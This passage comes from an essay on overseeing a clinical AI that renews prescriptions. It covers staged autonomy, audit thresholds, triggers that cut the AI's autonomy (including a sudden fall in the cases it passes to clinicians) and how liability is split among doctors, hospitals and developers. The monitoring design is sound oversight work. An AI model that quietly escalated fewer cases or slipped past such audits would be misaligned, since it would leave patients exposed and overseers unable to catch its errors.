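| 1 | Draft each renewal | A clinician approves every draft, recording a decision first in one case in ten | No serious error in 3,000 audited drafts, and at least 40 of 50 planted errors caught |
| 2 | Send the renewal after a one-day delay | A clinician reviews each one and can stop it during the delay | No serious error in another 3,000 |
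| 3 | Send the renewal at once | Clinicians handle exceptions and audit 300 random renewals a month | – |

The safety case includes the claim that serious errors occur in no more than about 1 renewal in 1,000, and compares that rate with the clinicians' own. It also lists what could still go wrong, such as a patient not mentioning a pregnancy or a blood test result from another hospital never reaching the record. Each renewal adds the next potassium test to the ledger, along with the name of the clinician responsible for that test.

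The committee also agrees in advance what would reduce the AI's autonomy:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A serious error reaches a patient | Return to Stage 1 until the committee has found and fixed the cause |
| The link to laboratory results fails | No automatic renewals until it works again |
| The developer changes the model | Return to Stage 1 and repeat the tests |
| The AI suddenly passes a third fewer cases to clinicians | Return to Stage 2 until somebody explains the change |
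| Audits fall more than a week behind | Return to Stage 2 until the clinic catches up |

The AMA wants a similar trigger for AI tools that insurers use to review care, with new audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. With such a trigger, a clinic whose vendor updates its model every two months would never get past Stage 1, which takes at least three months. The committee might accept a shorter test for minor updates, but it would need a way to tell which updates are minor.

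Approving every renewal takes about 67 hours a month at four minutes each, while the audits in Stage 3 take 20. The clinic saves about 47 hours a month, minus the time it spends on exceptions and the committee. If the same 1,000 renewals were split equally among ten drugs, and each drug needed its own 3,000 drafts, Stage 1 would take two and a half years. Several clinics could pool their results, but a problem with one clinic's laboratory link might then not show up in the average.

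### Responsibility without control

Oversight can also harm the people who provide it. A doctor given one minute to approve a renewal may be blamed for an error that nobody could have found in that time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. On this view, the clinician's signature mainly protects the developer and the hospital.

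Doctors' groups have made this complaint for some time. In a 2025 position on the US government's AI plans, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for liability to be apportioned appropriately and for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive. In October 2026 comments on generative AI devices, provider groups made a similar case, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya reports.

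Doctors also want to stay in charge. AMA policy calls for AI tools in areas such as diagnosis and prescribing to be used within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A developer could fairly object that physicians are asking for authority over the software without liability for its mistakes.

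The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told the FDA in October 2026 that a device's risk rating should reflect whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. This is reasonable if the review works. But if nobody measures what share of errors reviewers catch, the developer gets a lower risk rating for a safeguard that may not work, and the reviewer is the obvious person to blame when it fails.

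The physicians' two demands are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls, as *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes. Physicians would answer for their judgement in individual cases, hospitals for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations.

In the stroke case, the developer would be mainly responsible for the missing warfarin if it knew that the agent searched only the hospital's own records and didn't tell anyone. The hospital would be mainly responsible if the agent displayed a warning but the hospital gave the neurologist thirty seconds per order. The neurologist would be mainly responsible if they saw the warning and had time to ask the patient's wife but didn't. Real cases will often mix all three, and a proposal in a journal doesn't bind a court. The hospital would at least need to keep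 records of what the neurologist saw and how long they had.

Moving all liability away from clinicians would also give them less reason to check carefully. It would be better to protect them by giving them the right to refuse reviews beyond the caseload limit, and by requiring developers to prove any benefit they claim from having a reviewer. For some tasks, such as adjusting an insulin pump every few minutes, nobody can approve each action in time. Naming an approver for these tasks would be misleading, so the developer and the hospital should instead be held responsible for how the system performs within the limits they set.
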